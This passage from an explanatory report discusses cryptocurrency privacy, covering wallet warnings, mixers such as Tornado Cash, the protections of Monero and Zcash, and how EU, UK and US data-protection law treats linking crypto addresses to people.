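Smirnov and colleagues suggest that wallet software warn users when they copy a transaction's identifier, since anyone who sees it can look up the addresses involved. They also want wallets to make several addresses easier to manage. Neither idea would cost much, but people may get used to dismissing the warnings, and the researchers didn't test whether the warnings change behaviour.

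Using a new address for each payment makes a person's addresses harder to link. Many Bitcoin wallets do this automatically, but spending coins from several addresses together links those addresses again. On Ethereum, a new address usually needs ether for fees before it can send anything, and sending that ether from an old address connects the two.

A mixer is a service or program that takes in coins from many people and pays them out at new addresses, so that observers can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Smirnov and colleagues write that mixers "make linkage attacks impossible," but they offer no test, and the claim is too strong. In the shopping study by Goldfeder and colleagues, trackers could identify most wallets despite mixing. Mixing left several possible sources for each purchase, but a tracker who saw two purchases could narrow them down, because the buyer's wallet was a possible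 source of both.

That study tested Bitcoin mixing. Ethereum mixers work differently, but their users can still make revealing mistakes. Béres and colleagues found that some people who used Tornado Cash, the best-known Ethereum mixer, withdrew their coins to the same address they had deposited from. Even for careful users, a mixer doesn't erase transactions made before the deposit. If someone's posts describe an earlier trade, an attacker can still match the posts to the old address and see what it held.

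Monero offers stronger protection because it hides every amount, sends each payment to a one-time address and mixes the coin being spent with 15 decoys. An attacker who reads how much someone paid cannot search the blockchain for a matching amount. Early versions were weaker because they let users spend coins without decoys. Observers knew those coins had been spent, so they could rule them out when they appeared as decoys in other payments.

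Zcash hides the sender, recipient and amount of a payment between two shielded addresses, but people can also use public addresses. If someone moves 37.182 coins from a public address to a shielded one, then moves almost exactly that amount to a public address an hour later, the amount and timing may link the two transactions. Neither coin protects people from a leak of an exchange's customer records.

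These tools are also less convenient than ordinary coins. Some exchanges treat mixed coins as suspicious, and Binance stopped trading Monero in February 2024. The EU has adopted a rule, due to apply from July 2027, that will bar crypto companies from handling coins designed for anonymity.

The US Treasury sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash in 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court found that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Americans could then lawfully use the mixer again, but not to launder money. Running such a service remained risky, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

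### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. Krčo and colleagues explain that data with names removed is pseudonymous and still covered by the law. Data counts as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. That test includes the cost and time of identification, so cheap agents can turn anonymous data into personal data even if the data itself doesn't change. Under UK guidance, organisations testing whether data is anonymous should now specifically consider language models.

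The same test applies to crypto addresses. An address is clearly personal data for an exchange that knows its owner, and may also be personal data for others who could realistically identify the owner. In 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed that pseudonymous data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

The UK's anonymity standard for health data requires every combination of recorded facts to fit at least five people. A list of five tokens someone has used would fail this standard, since it often singles out one Ethereum address.

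Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to compile facts about someone in the EU, even if every fact is already online. The law exempts purely personal or household activity. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but transactions on a public blockchain are hard to erase.

The United States has no equally broad federal law. California's privacy act applies mainly to larger businesses and excludes much publicly available information. Federal law restricts reports that companies sell for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, and stalking and harassment laws can apply to how someone uses a dossier. Compiling a dossier from public sources is otherwise generally legal.

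Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Such limits could restrain police forces, employers and data brokers, but burglars and scammers will ignore them. Leaked records also put crypto holders at risk, so the legal duty of exchanges and tax offices to secure those records may matter more to holders than any ban on profiling.
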